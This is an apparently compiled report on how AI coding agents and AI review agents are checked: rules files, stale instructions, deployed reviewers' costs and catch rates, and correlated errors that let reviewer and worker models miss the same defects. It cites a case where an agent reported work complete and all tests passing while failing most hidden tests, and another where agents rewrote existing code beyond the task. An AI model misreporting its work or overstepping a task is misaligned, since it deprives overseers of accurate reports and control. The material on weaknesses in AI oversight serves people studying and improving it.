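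The verifier makes mistakes too. It agreed with the researchers' inspection in 86% of cases with one model and 83% with another, and it accepted 9.3% of the attempts that the benchmarks' hidden results counted as failures. MemGuard's later checks kept 38 of 60 wrongly accepted lessons out of active memory but let in the other 22. MemGuard also held up better than the filter when the researchers corrupted 30% of the verdicts at random. But a verifier that makes the same mistake every time would accept bad lessons that agree with one another, and a check for conflicts wouldn't find them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee protection against systematic errors.

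*Verifiable Memory* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses verifiers only while training a model to add, revise and delete memories. This avoids having to run a verifier in daily use, but it also means that no separate model judges whether a new memory is true at that stage.

### Do rules files help?

In the main experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, four coding agents worked on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had committed a rules file. Each agent attempted each task without a rules file, with the developers' file, and with a file written by a model. The agents could not see the tests that decided success.

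On average, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% and the model-written files lowered it by 2%. Neither change is statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of file is (p = 0.038). The paper's introduction gives that difference as 7%, which doesn't match these averages. On 300 further tasks from popular repositories, model-written files made almost no difference to the success rate. The model-written files raised running costs by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

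The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which accounts for the extra cost. Most model-written files contained an overview of the repository, but this didn't help agents reach the relevant code sooner. The developers' files probably did better because a developer may know something that isn't in the code, whereas a model writes down what another agent could learn from the code anyway. Gloaguen and colleagues advise people to include only instructions that an agent couldn't learn from the code.

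Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found no gain either, in 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs without a rules file and 56% with one, while Codex passed 59% without and 57% with. Khatri found that in the near misses the agents had failed through lack of skill. In one, the agent tried again after a login had expired, when the right design was to renew the login beforehand. The sample is too small to rule out a useful effect, since Khatri estimates that it would detect even a 30-point difference only 57% of the time. One file did save work by warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, after which Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7.

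Both experiments measured whether the code passed tests. Many review rules cover things a test may not measure, such as where a function belongs or how to name it, so a file that doesn't raise the pass rate may still be useful as a standard for review. But agents followed files that made no measurable difference to their success, so the fact that agents follow a file doesn't show that the file is good.

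### How many rules can an agent follow at once?

Teams tend to add a rule after each mistake, so rules files grow. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 simple rules for a piece of writing, such as a word limit or a required opening. With 80 rules, no answer from any model followed all of them. The models may still have followed most of the rules. If a model followed each rule 95% of the time, and its lapses were independent, it would follow all 80 only 1.7% of the time (0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 0.017).

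When given more rules, models do drop many of them. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of this research, describes IFScale, a 2025 test in which models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. The best of 20 models included 68% of them, and the errors were mostly omissions. Real instructions cause trouble at much lower numbers because many are conditional or depend on a tool. The instructions that *AGENTIF* (2025) collected from real agent applications averaged 1,723 words and about 12 requirements each. Kutomanov reports that the best model in that test fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions.

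The length of an instruction file may matter less than the number of rules that apply at once. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code with one simple rule, to start every function with a particular comment. Neither file length, which ranged from 25 to 500 lines, nor a contradictory rule in a second file detectably changed how often the agent obeyed. Within a session, the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each further function the agent wrote, though the pattern varied by task and McMillan noticed it only during the analysis. An agent can therefore follow one easily recognised rule in a long file, but the study doesn't show that it would follow fifty.

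A reviewer with the same file as the worker has to apply all the same rules, and it may not notice which ones the worker dropped. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) measured how well models follow up to ten rules at a time. Kutomanov reports that, with ten rules, a judge passed 66% of the answers as following all of them, while a program that checked the same requirements passed only 21%.

Judges also change the rules they are supposed to apply. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) includes a case in which the rubric required output in Chinese, but the judge approved English because the user had written in English. In another, a judge failed an answer for not explicitly calling a safety setting necessary, although the rubric did not require the answer to say so.

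### When the rule is wrong

Suppose the billing company used to store money as decimal dollars and has since changed its ledger to whole cents, but nobody has updated the rules file. The worker reads the file and writes a function that returns a refund of 13.33, along with a test that expects 13.33. The test passes. The reviewer starts in a fresh session, searches the rules file for anything about money and finds the old rule. The function complies, so the reviewer approves it. The ledger treats 13.33 as cents, so the customer receives 13 cents instead of $13.33.

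In the original example, the reviewer found the fault by comparing the code with the rules file, but here the same comparison leads it to approve the fault. A second reviewer with the same file would probably agree, which would make the mistake look well checked.

A more careful reviewer might follow the refund into the ledger and notice the disagreement, but still conclude that the ledger is wrong because it breaks the written rule. If the worker then changes the ledger to expect dollars, the subscription price stored as 1999 becomes $1,999.

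Xu and Wu (2026) show in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* that coding agents often follow outdated rules even when the existing code contradicts them. They built 40 small software projects in which the code consistently used one convention and the rules file required another. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%.

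Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. In one reply, it said the existing code broke the rules. In a system of agents, its warning would go to the orchestrator, and a person would hear about the conflict only if the orchestrator passed the warning on. Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. It rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

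Money was one of two exceptions. Claude Code followed the outdated file in fewer than half of its choices about money, so the billing failure is less likely with that agent than the average suggests. But Xu and Wu cite an earlier experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues in which an outdated rule led agents to write decimal arithmetic, even though the existing code used whole cents.

Outdated rules files are common. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which developers never modified 73.8% of the configuration files for AI tools after adding them, though some of those files may still be accurate. In another study, of 356 public repositories, a checking program found that 23% had rules files referring to code that no longer existed. Active projects have outdated files too. For 13 days after the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for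 building web pages, a file for agents still specified version 18.

Xu and Wu trace the agents' behaviour to a safeguard. A web page or file may contain hidden text meant to take control of an agent, so developers train models to give instructions priority over anything a tool returns. The agent receives the rules file as an instruction but sees the code only through a tool, so an outdated description of the code in that file takes priority over the code itself.

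This explanation should also apply to reviewers, because they receive the rules file in the same way, but Xu and Wu tested only workers. Research on judges suggests that reviewers may follow the rules less closely. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often disregard the reference answer when it conflicts with what they learned in training. A reviewer might therefore object to decimal money even if the rules file requires it. The same tendency could lead it to reject a correct but unusual rule. *Do Before You Judge* (2025), which has a judge answer the question before grading, found that a judge with a wrong answer may mark down correct work. A model also can't learn from training which unit a particular company's ledger uses.

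A rule can also cause harm without being out of date. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four agents a one-page rules file that required idempotency keys, which let a server recognise a repeated request so that it doesn't, for example, charge a customer twice. The tasks didn't ask for these keys, and another rule in the file was to do exactly what the task asked. Three agents followed the task and scored about as well as they did without the file. Codex added the keys, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported that the work was complete and all tests passed, but it failed more than half of the hidden tests. The tests it had added did pass. This shows that a worker's own tests offer little protection when the worker has misapplied a rule, because the tests can contain the same mistake. Dhuri ran each combination only once, and the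 11 steps came from four repositories, so the result doesn't show how often this happens.

The remedy with the best evidence is a one-sentence instruction that Xu and Wu added to the user's own settings. It says that existing code takes precedence when the documentation disagrees with it, and that the agent should report each disagreement. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, stopped rewriting it and passed all the tests. However, in every project in the study, the documentation was wrong and the code was right. If the billing company had just decided to move to whole cents, the new rule would be right, and the instruction would steer agents towards the outdated code.

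Teams can reduce this problem by separating decisions from descriptions. An agent can check a description, such as "The ledger stores whole cents", by reading the ledger. A decision, such as "New code must store whole cents", still holds when older code breaks it. Xu and Wu draw a similar distinction and suggest training models to check descriptions against the code.

A person should approve changes to decisions. This takes much less time than reading all the code, because a new rule may be one line long but affect hundreds of later changes. Anthropic offers this option for dreaming. Approval can become a formality, though, as happened with many pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied, and a one-line rule without a reason is easy to wave through. Each rule therefore needs a date and a source. The billing rule could read:

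> Store all money as whole cents. Source: billing team's decision of 3 March 2026, when ledger.py changed. Recheck by 3 September 2026.

The date lets a reviewer see whether the ledger has changed since somebody wrote the rule, and the source shows whom to ask. The recheck date matters because many files never change after their first version. When that date passes, the rule should go back to a person for review rather than disappear, since a rule that prevents a rare but serious mistake may look unused because it works. MemGuard offers the closest experimental support for expiry. It records when the verifier checked each memory and archives stale ones, but its experiments removed all the upkeep at once, so they don't show how much expiry contributed.

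### When past work becomes the standard

Agents also learn what is normal from the code around them, and that code may contain mistakes that no rule covers. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports researchers' warning that agent-written code, tests and documents gradually become both the model for new work and the standard reviewers judge it by.

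Suppose the first billing reviewer had not asked about rounding and had approved the function that rounds down. Another agent later copies the function to add refunds for annual subscriptions and writes a test that expects 1332 cents. A third agent writes in the documentation that refunds round down. The code, tests and documentation now agree, but only because they all come from one choice that no person made. If a new worker rounds to the nearest cent, the reviewer will probably report that as the error.

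This could happen in OpenAI's repository, where Codex copies existing patterns and agents also write the tests, documentation and review comments. People still decide what to build and turn users' feedback into requirements, so users' complaints provide an outside check. But users are much more likely to report a broken page than a refund that is a cent too low.

Two of the remedies for outdated rules can make this problem worse. In a repository written by agents, an instruction to follow existing code gives earlier agents' habits priority over the written rules. An agent that corrects documents to match the code could also remove a sound decision because the code had drifted from it. If the documentation contains the developer's rule on rounding to the nearest cent but most of the code rounds down, the doc-gardening agent might propose deleting the rule, and nobody has to review its pull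 request.

The team's golden principles partly counteract this, because the background agents apply them to old code as well as new. But the agents can correct only the patterns that a principle covers. The same agents also update the quality grades, so an engineer who relies on the grades is trusting the agents to assess their own work.

A team therefore needs some standards that agents can't revise to match their output. It could protect people's decisions, so that an agent can propose changes to them but can't merge those changes. It could also keep examples that come from outside the repository. For the billing program, an accountant could work out twenty refunds by hand, including some that involve a fraction of a cent, and the team could store the answers where agents can't edit them. The function that rounds down would then fail on a refund of 1332.67 cents, even if many other functions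 had copied it.

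## What do review agents catch in everyday use, and what do they cost?

Anthropic, Cloudflare and OpenAI run review agents on their own engineers' code every day and have published figures on them. Each company measured its own system, and Anthropic and OpenAI also sell theirs. None has published the share of real defects that its reviewer finds in everyday code, so the figures are much better evidence of the agents' cost and popularity than of how well they catch defects.

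### How the deployed reviewers work

When an engineer opens a pull request, Anthropic's Code Review service starts several agents at once. Each looks for a different kind of problem and can read the surrounding code as well as the changed lines. Anthropic's documentation, *Code Review*, describes a further step that checks each suspected problem against the code's actual behavior to remove false alarms. The service then combines duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines. It labels bugs "important" if the team should fix them before merging and smaller problems "nits", with a separate label for bugs that predate the change.

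The agents read the repository's CLAUDE.md file and by default report new violations of it as nits. They also report changes that make a statement in CLAUDE.md outdated, which could catch some of the stale rules that Xu and Wu studied. A second file, REVIEW.md, is only for reviews, and every agent in the review receives its contents as the highest-priority instructions. A team can use it to require a specific line of code as evidence for any claim about behaviour, or to limit the number of nits. Unless a team asks for more, the service looks for bugs that would break the running product and doesn't report missing tests.

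Code Review never approves or blocks a change. Its status on the pull request stays neutral whether it finds a serious bug, finds nothing or crashes halfway, so an engineer has to read the title to tell a clean review from a failed one.

*Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the review system at Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites. A coordinator agent starts up to seven specialists, covering security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, the company's engineering rules and the upkeep of AGENTS.md. A change of ten lines or fewer normally gets one general reviewer, but any change to login or encryption code gets the full set. The coordinator merges duplicate findings, drops those it considers speculative and reads the source code when it is unsure. It then approves the change, or blocks it if it finds a critical problem. The rules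 lean towards approval, so one warning in an otherwise clean change doesn't stop it. An engineer can override the reviewer by writing "break glass" in a comment.

| | Anthropic | Cloudflare | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a review | $15–25 | $1.19 | not given |
| Time for a review | about 20 minutes (average) | 3 min 39 s (median) | not given |
| How much it reports | 7.5 findings on changes over 1,000 lines, 0.5 on changes under 50 | 1.2 findings per review | comments on 36% of changes written entirely by its agent |
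| Company's evidence of quality | engineers marked under 1% of findings wrong | engineers overrode it on 0.6% of changes | authors changed the code after 52.7% of comments |

Anthropic's review costs 13 to 21 times as much as Cloudflare's, though the averages cover different things. Cloudflare's average includes tiny changes and repeat reviews. Each change went through 2.7 reviews on average, which brings the cost to about $3.20 per change. Cloudflare also counts one model as free because it runs on the company's own service. Anthropic's price also applies to each review, so a team that requests one after every update to a pull request pays several times. At the company He and colleagues studied, each developer opened about 44 pull requests a month, so reviewing each one once at $20 would cost almost $900 per developer per month. That may be cheap if the reviews prevent outages, but nobody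 has run both systems on the same code to find out whether Anthropic's catches more.

### What they find, and what they do badly

Anthropic describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken the login system of a live service. The review agent marked it critical, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it. At TrueNAS, which makes storage software, the agent found a bug in code next to a change it was reviewing. The bug erased the stored encryption keys every time the system synchronised. A person reading only the changed lines would have had little reason to look there.

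Cloudflare's figures cover 131,246 reviews of 48,095 changes between 10 March and 9 April 2026. The agents produced 159,103 findings, and nearly half came from the code-quality reviewer. Cloudflare says the security reviewer had the highest proportion of critical findings, at 4%, but in its own table the figure for code quality is 8.6%. The total number of findings may count the same problem more than once, because the agents have to repeat any unfixed finding each time the engineer updates the change.

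Cloudflare reports several limits of its review agents. They often lack information about why a system was designed the way it was or whether a change moves it in the right direction. They can flag a change to how other programs must call a service, but they can't confirm that all those programs have been updated. They also miss bugs that appear only when two operations happen in a particular order. Large changes cost more to review and can fill much of the coordinator's context window.

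In the test by Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI's reviewer found a larger share of the known problems in human-written code than in code written by Codex, the kind that now most needs review. Its performance also fell faster on the Codex code when they cut its computing budget. They suggest that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to check. When the reviewer could access the whole repository and run code, it caught a larger share of the problems, and a larger share of its findings were real defects.

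### Why false alarms matter so much

Suppose a reviewer examines 200 changes, 20 of which contain a defect. It catches 12 of the defective changes (60%) and wrongly flags 18 of the 180 clean ones (10%). The developers receive 30 findings, and only 12 are real, so precision is 40%. Precision is this low despite a 10% false-alarm rate because there are nine times as many clean changes as defective ones.

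Precision also depends on how often the coding agent makes mistakes. If a better agent makes only 10 defective changes in 200, the same reviewer reports 6 real defects and 19 false ones, so its precision falls to 24% and developers waste more time on its findings.

People stop reading a review tool's comments when they are usually wrong, and after that it hardly matters how many problems the tool catches. At Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, engineers ignored earlier review tools because the comments were shallow or noisy. Cloudflare's first attempt, a single model with a simple prompt, reported syntax errors that didn't exist and suggested adding error handling to functions that already had it.

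One remedy is to check each finding again before a developer sees it. Suppose this second check keeps 90% of the real findings and drops 80% of the false ones.

| In 200 changes with 20 defects | First reviewer | After the second check |
|---|---|---|
| Real findings | 12 | 10.8 |
| False findings | 18 | 3.6 |
| Precision | 40% | 75% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 54% |

The developers now have about 14 findings to read instead of 30, at the price of roughly one more missed defect. Whether that is a good trade depends on what a missed defect costs. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a finding as

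P(correct) × C(saved) − C(checking) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

where P is a probability and C a cost. Say that a real finding saves an hour of later work, that checking any finding takes ten minutes, and that a false alarm costs a further ten minutes in interruption and lost trust. At 40% precision, a finding is worth 24 − 10 − 6 = 8 minutes on average, and the 30 findings together save four hours. At 75% precision, each is worth 32.5 minutes, and the smaller number of findings saves nearly eight hours.

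But the answer changes for serious defects. The second check removes 14.4 false findings and 1.2 real ones, which spares the developers 300 minutes. If each missed defect would take up more than 250 minutes, the team would save time by reading every finding. A company might therefore want a strict filter for an internal dashboard and none for payment code. By the same formula, a correct finding can be worthless. If fixing a typo in a code comment saves nobody any time, the developers lose the time they spend reading about it.

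A team can shift this balance with instructions alone. Trębacz and colleagues report that GPT-5 finds more of the real problems but is less precise when they ask for every possible issue, and that the opposite happens when they ask only for serious bugs it is sure about. OpenAI put precision first, while Anthropic aimed for more complete reviews. Cat Wu, who leads product for Claude Code, told the technology publisher O'Reilly that her team plotted the number of agents and the thoroughness of the review against the number of bugs found, and picked a setting with very high recall. Five to ten agents run on each change. Anthropic hasn't published that plot, which would be more informative than any figure in its announcement.

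### Getting rid of false findings

Cloudflare credits much of its low number of findings to a list of things each specialist must not report. The security reviewer, for example, may not report theoretical risks with unlikely preconditions, or suggest extra protection where existing protection is adequate. Such lists may soon be outdated. Wu and her colleague Thariq Shihipar told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that their team now gives its newest models more context and fewer prohibitions, because prohibitions can conflict with what the user asks for. They were discussing instructions for a coding agent, though, and a reviewer may still need instructions on what its readers consider noise.

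A developer who copied Cloudflare's design on a laptop found the coordinator was the weak point. In *I Rebuilt Cloudflare's AI Code Review in a 250-Line Workflow*, the first coordinator received 43 findings at once and kept them all. The developer then gave each finding to a separate agent on a stronger model, with instructions to assume the finding was wrong and try to disprove it from the source code. This version dropped 14 findings.

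The account is a warning that a second check can cost money and remove nothing. It doesn't show which of the three changes helped, because the developer made them all at once. No one independently confirmed that the 14 findings were false. If the stronger model is overloaded during a check, the workflow also drops the finding without reporting it, even if the finding is real. A team that adds a second check should therefore log the findings it drops and have a person read a sample.

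### Comments are not prevented defects

Before Anthropic introduced Code Review, 16% of its pull requests received substantive review comments, and now 54% do. These figures don't measure how many of the comments were about real defects, or how many of those defects would have reached users. The other 46% of pull requests may be clean, or the reviewer may have missed their defects.

The findings by size of change also don't show how good the reviewer is. Anthropic reports findings on 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and on 31% of those with fewer than 50. Large changes have more places for both real bugs and false alarms, so we would expect this pattern from either a good reviewer or a mediocre one.

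Precision could be below 99% even though engineers reportedly marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect, because an engineer who ignores a bad comment doesn't necessarily mark it. The current product puts a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button on each comment, and busy people often press neither. Anthropic doesn't say how many findings were marked at all. OpenAI's report that over 80% of reactions to its reviewer's comments were positive has the same weakness, because it covers only people who reacted.

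Counting the comments that led to a code change is a better measure, since it requires the author to do something. OpenAI publishes this figure, and Anthropic's customer dashboard counts comments resolved because a developer addressed the issue. But developers sometimes change harmless code to satisfy a reviewer, especially when an agent makes the edit for them.

Cloudflare is proudest of how rarely its engineers overrode the reviewer. They used "break glass" on only 288 changes in the month. Cloudflare doesn't say how many changes the reviewer blocked, so the figure is hard to judge. It would be impressive if the reviewer had blocked thousands, but it could also be low because a reviewer that leans towards approval gives engineers few reasons to override it.

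None of these measures counts the defects that the reviewer missed. In the example with 20 defective changes, a reviewer that reported only four problems, three of them real, would also have a precision of 75%. Developers might like it very much even though it would have missed 17 defects.

In one developer's account of using two review subagents, one found that any user could write in another person's chat by altering an identifier in the request. Another instance of the same model had just created this hole. But when the agent hid both the copy button and the buttons for rating an answer from users who hadn't logged in, both subagents defended the decision. Requiring a login made sense for rating an answer, which changes the company's database, but not for copying text, which changes nothing. The review would have counted as clean if the developer hadn't noticed the mistake, which the agent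 then fixed in two lines.

### Working backwards from failures

To measure a catch rate, a team needs a set of defects it knows about independently of the reviewer. It can plant them, as McAleese and colleagues did by having contractors insert bugs, though planted bugs may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. It can also trace production failures to the changes that caused them and check whether the reviewer reports the problems in those changes. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, a course for customers, recommends using pull requests and incident records to compare the defects caught before merging with those that reach production.

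Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat website. It doesn't give the number of incidents or explain how Anthropic decided that a finding would have prevented one.

OpenAI, which sells Codex, describes a test by Datadog in *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026). The team reconstructed old pull requests that had contributed to incidents, ran Codex on each, and asked the engineers responsible for those incidents whether its comments would have made a difference. They said yes in more than 10 cases, about 22% of the total, which implies that the team examined around 50 incidents. Codex did better than the other tools Datadog tried.

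These results are the closest thing to a catch rate from any of the operators, and they look much worse than the figures for comments. About two thirds of the bugs in Anthropic's analysis would still have reached users, and about 78% of Datadog's incidents would still have happened. But Datadog's changes had all passed code review, so the test set contained only problems that earlier reviewers had missed. Catching a fifth of those is a real addition to human review, but it doesn't measure how many ordinary bugs Codex would catch, which could be much higher.

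Hindsight may also have inflated the result. An engineer who knows what went wrong can recognise the cause in a vague comment that they would have dismissed at the time. In a fairer test, engineers who don't know the outcomes would see comments on a mix of these changes and harmless ones, and say which comments they would act on. This would also measure false alarms, which a test on known failures leaves out. It would still leave out failures that nobody noticed or traced to a change.

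Reviews can miss bugs that arise between systems. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic released a change to Claude Code that was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, after an hour without activity. Instead it cleared the reasoning on every later turn of the session, so the agent kept losing the reasons for its earlier actions. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the change passed several human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests and use by the company's own staff. The bug arose from the interaction of three systems, which fits Cloudflare's warning about effects across systems.

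Anthropic later reran Code Review on the faulty pull requests. The reviewer found the bug with Opus 4.7 and access to all the relevant repositories, but not with Opus 4.6. Anthropic concluded that reviewers needed access to more repositories and began adding it. We can't tell from one bug how much the newer model contributed and how much the extra code did.

### When no person approves the change

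Anthropic said in March 2026 that humans still decided whether to approve changes, but their reviews have since become more limited. Wu told O'Reilly that for most changes the human reviewer skims for obvious problems and breaches of design principles, and assumes that somebody has already made sure the code works. Engineers were still expected to understand every line their agents wrote. She told Willison that by July a responsible engineer still reviewed every change to the core of Claude Code, but increasingly Claude alone reviewed changes to its outer layers.

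The team took more than six months to reach this point. At first, people reviewed everything. When the automated reviewer seemed to be catching 100% of the issues in certain files, the team stopped requiring a person to review those files. The 100% counts only issues that somebody found, and once people stop reading the files, they stop finding the issues the reviewer missed. The team then learns about those issues mainly from incidents. It adds each change that caused an incident to a set of tests and checks that new versions of the reviewer catch it. This guards against repeats of known failures, but a new kind of failure has to reach users before it can enter the set.

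Meta has published the largest set of results on what happens after automated approval. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR that had reviewed 535,290 code changes and merged 331,720 of them. A statistical model first estimates the chance that a change will cause an incident, and RADAR sends the riskier ones to people. A language model then reads most of the remaining changes. It can accept a change only if everything in it fits a safe category, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

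RADAR's changes were reverted at one third the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate. Unlike review comments, these outcomes matter to users. But RADAR accepts only changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. Many of them come from standard sets of instructions for an agent, and Meta admits such a set only if its changes caused no incidents in the previous 60 days.

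This selection alone could produce a large difference. Adams and colleagues illustrate their risk model with a setting that flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% would contain the remaining 40%, so their incident rate would be about one thirteenth that of the flagged changes, even if no person or agent reviewed anything. RADAR often uses much stricter settings, so the one-fiftieth figure is weak evidence of how well its language model reviews code. Adams and colleagues say that the comparison is not a causal estimate.

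Meta could test how automatic approval affects incidents by sending a random half of the changes that qualify for it to human reviewers, then comparing the incidents that follow in each half. Incidents are rare among low-risk changes, so the test would need a great many changes, but RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 in a day.

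## Why do reviewers miss the same errors as the agents they check?

Some tasks are hard for every model, so a reviewer tends to overlook mistakes where a worker tends to make them. Models also learn from much of the same text, which can give them the same misconceptions. If both agents read the same notes, a wrong rule there can mislead them both. A review therefore removes fewer mistakes than you would expect from how often each agent fails on its own.

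### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose a worker makes a mistake in 20% of its tasks, and a reviewer, averaged over the same tasks, has a 40% chance of overlooking a mistake if there is one. If the two fail independently, a mistake gets past both of them in 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of tasks. If they don't, the product needs a correction:

P(mistake escapes) = P(worker errs) × P(reviewer overlooks it) + covariance

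The covariance is positive when both agents do worse on the same tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 2% chance of a mistake and a 10% chance that the reviewer overlooks it. The other half are hard, and the same chances are 38% and 70%. The averages are still 20% and 40%, but the reviewer misses a mistake in 0.2% of the easy tasks and 26.6% of the hard ones, or 13.4% overall. The covariance is the difference between that 13.4% and the product of the two averages, 8%, which is 5.4 percentage points.

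This reviewer misses 67% of the mistakes the worker actually makes (13.4 out of 20), because most of those mistakes are in hard tasks. If a team tested the reviewer by planting bugs evenly across easy and hard tasks, they would measure a miss rate of only 40%.

Adding more reviewers has the same problem, because they tend to miss the same defects. Suppose each reviewer misses half of all defects with probability 0.1 and the other half with probability 0.7, for an average of 0.4. Two reviewers both miss 1% of the easy defects and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% of all defects. If each reviewer missed every defect with probability 0.4, they would both miss only 16%. With five reviewers, the share that all of them miss is 8.4% rather than 1%. The first reviewer catches most of the easy defects, so seven eighths of those left for the second are hard, and the second misses 62.5% of what is left.

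The reviewers in this example never influence each other. Their misses coincide only because some defects are harder to see than others.

The model comes from research on software for uses such as flight control, where a failure can kill people. Engineers had proposed that several teams write the same program from one specification. The versions would run side by side, and the system would act on the majority's output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed what this gains when inputs differ in difficulty. Let θ be the share of programmers whose program would fail on a given input. For two programs chosen at random,

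P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

With the reviewers above, that is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25. Programs fail independently on average only if the variance is zero, which requires practically every input to be equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely for most software. They had no data on real difficulty, so they assumed plausible values, under which an average program failed on about 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five versions cut that rate by a factor of about 100, compared with more than 100,000 if the versions had failed independently.

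### Independent programs that failed together

For their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million further tests and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

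Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Given their individual failure rates, only about 126 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, each program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two may be in the same direction (an angle of 0 degrees) or in opposite directions (180 degrees), and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson didn't blame the specification. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, or that testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones. If testing does this, a reviewer that sees code only after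 it has passed the tests will mostly see the mistakes that other reviewers also miss.

Supporters of the method disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. Their original conclusion rejected the assumption that versions fail independently only for this one problem, and didn't claim that using several versions is useless.

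Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with agents instead of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The researchers traced many of these failures to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

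Voting still helped, though far less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. An average program failed 387 times in the million tests, and an average group of three, using the majority's answer, failed 131 times. With independent failures at the same rates, the average group would have failed less than once.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. Taking a majority vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain they would have seen if the programs had failed independently, and the share of that gain fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. They also read the faulty code and found that programs failing on different tests often had the same underlying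 fault.

### Language models choose the same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared errors among more than 350 models, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. One leaderboard covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the other covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

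On the leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% at random. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than if they guessed at random, but the reason they agree makes little difference to a review. A reviewer that checks an answer by working it out for itself approves a mistake if it reaches the same wrong answer, but still objects if it reaches a different one.

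Kim and colleagues found that errors matched more often between models from the same company or with the same basic design. Errors also matched more often between more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for these similarities.

A pair of better models can let fewer mistakes through even when their errors are more correlated. Suppose two models are each wrong on 30% of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. They are then wrong together on about 13% of questions. If two better models are each wrong on 10% and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, they are wrong together on only 6.4%. But the second model in the better pair could catch at most 36% of the first one's errors, compared with 56% in the weaker pair, so the review contributes less.

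Kim and colleagues also used one model as a judge, grading the others against its own answers. The judge scored weaker models too high because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also scored stronger models too low, since it couldn't credit a right answer to a question it had got wrong. A reviewer weaker than the worker could therefore both approve shared mistakes and reject good work.

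Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges that had to decide for themselves whether an answer was right. They first needed a measure of similarity that didn't rate two models as alike merely because both were accurate. Two models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them even if their errors are independent (81% both right and 1% both wrong). The measure therefore counts only agreement beyond that level:

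similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models actually agree on 91% of the questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. For questions with more options, the measure counts different wrong answers as disagreement and also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

Goel and colleagues asked 39 models the same questions once with multiple-choice options, to measure similarity, and once with free answers for nine judges to mark. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%. On the multiple-choice version, which had an answer key, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

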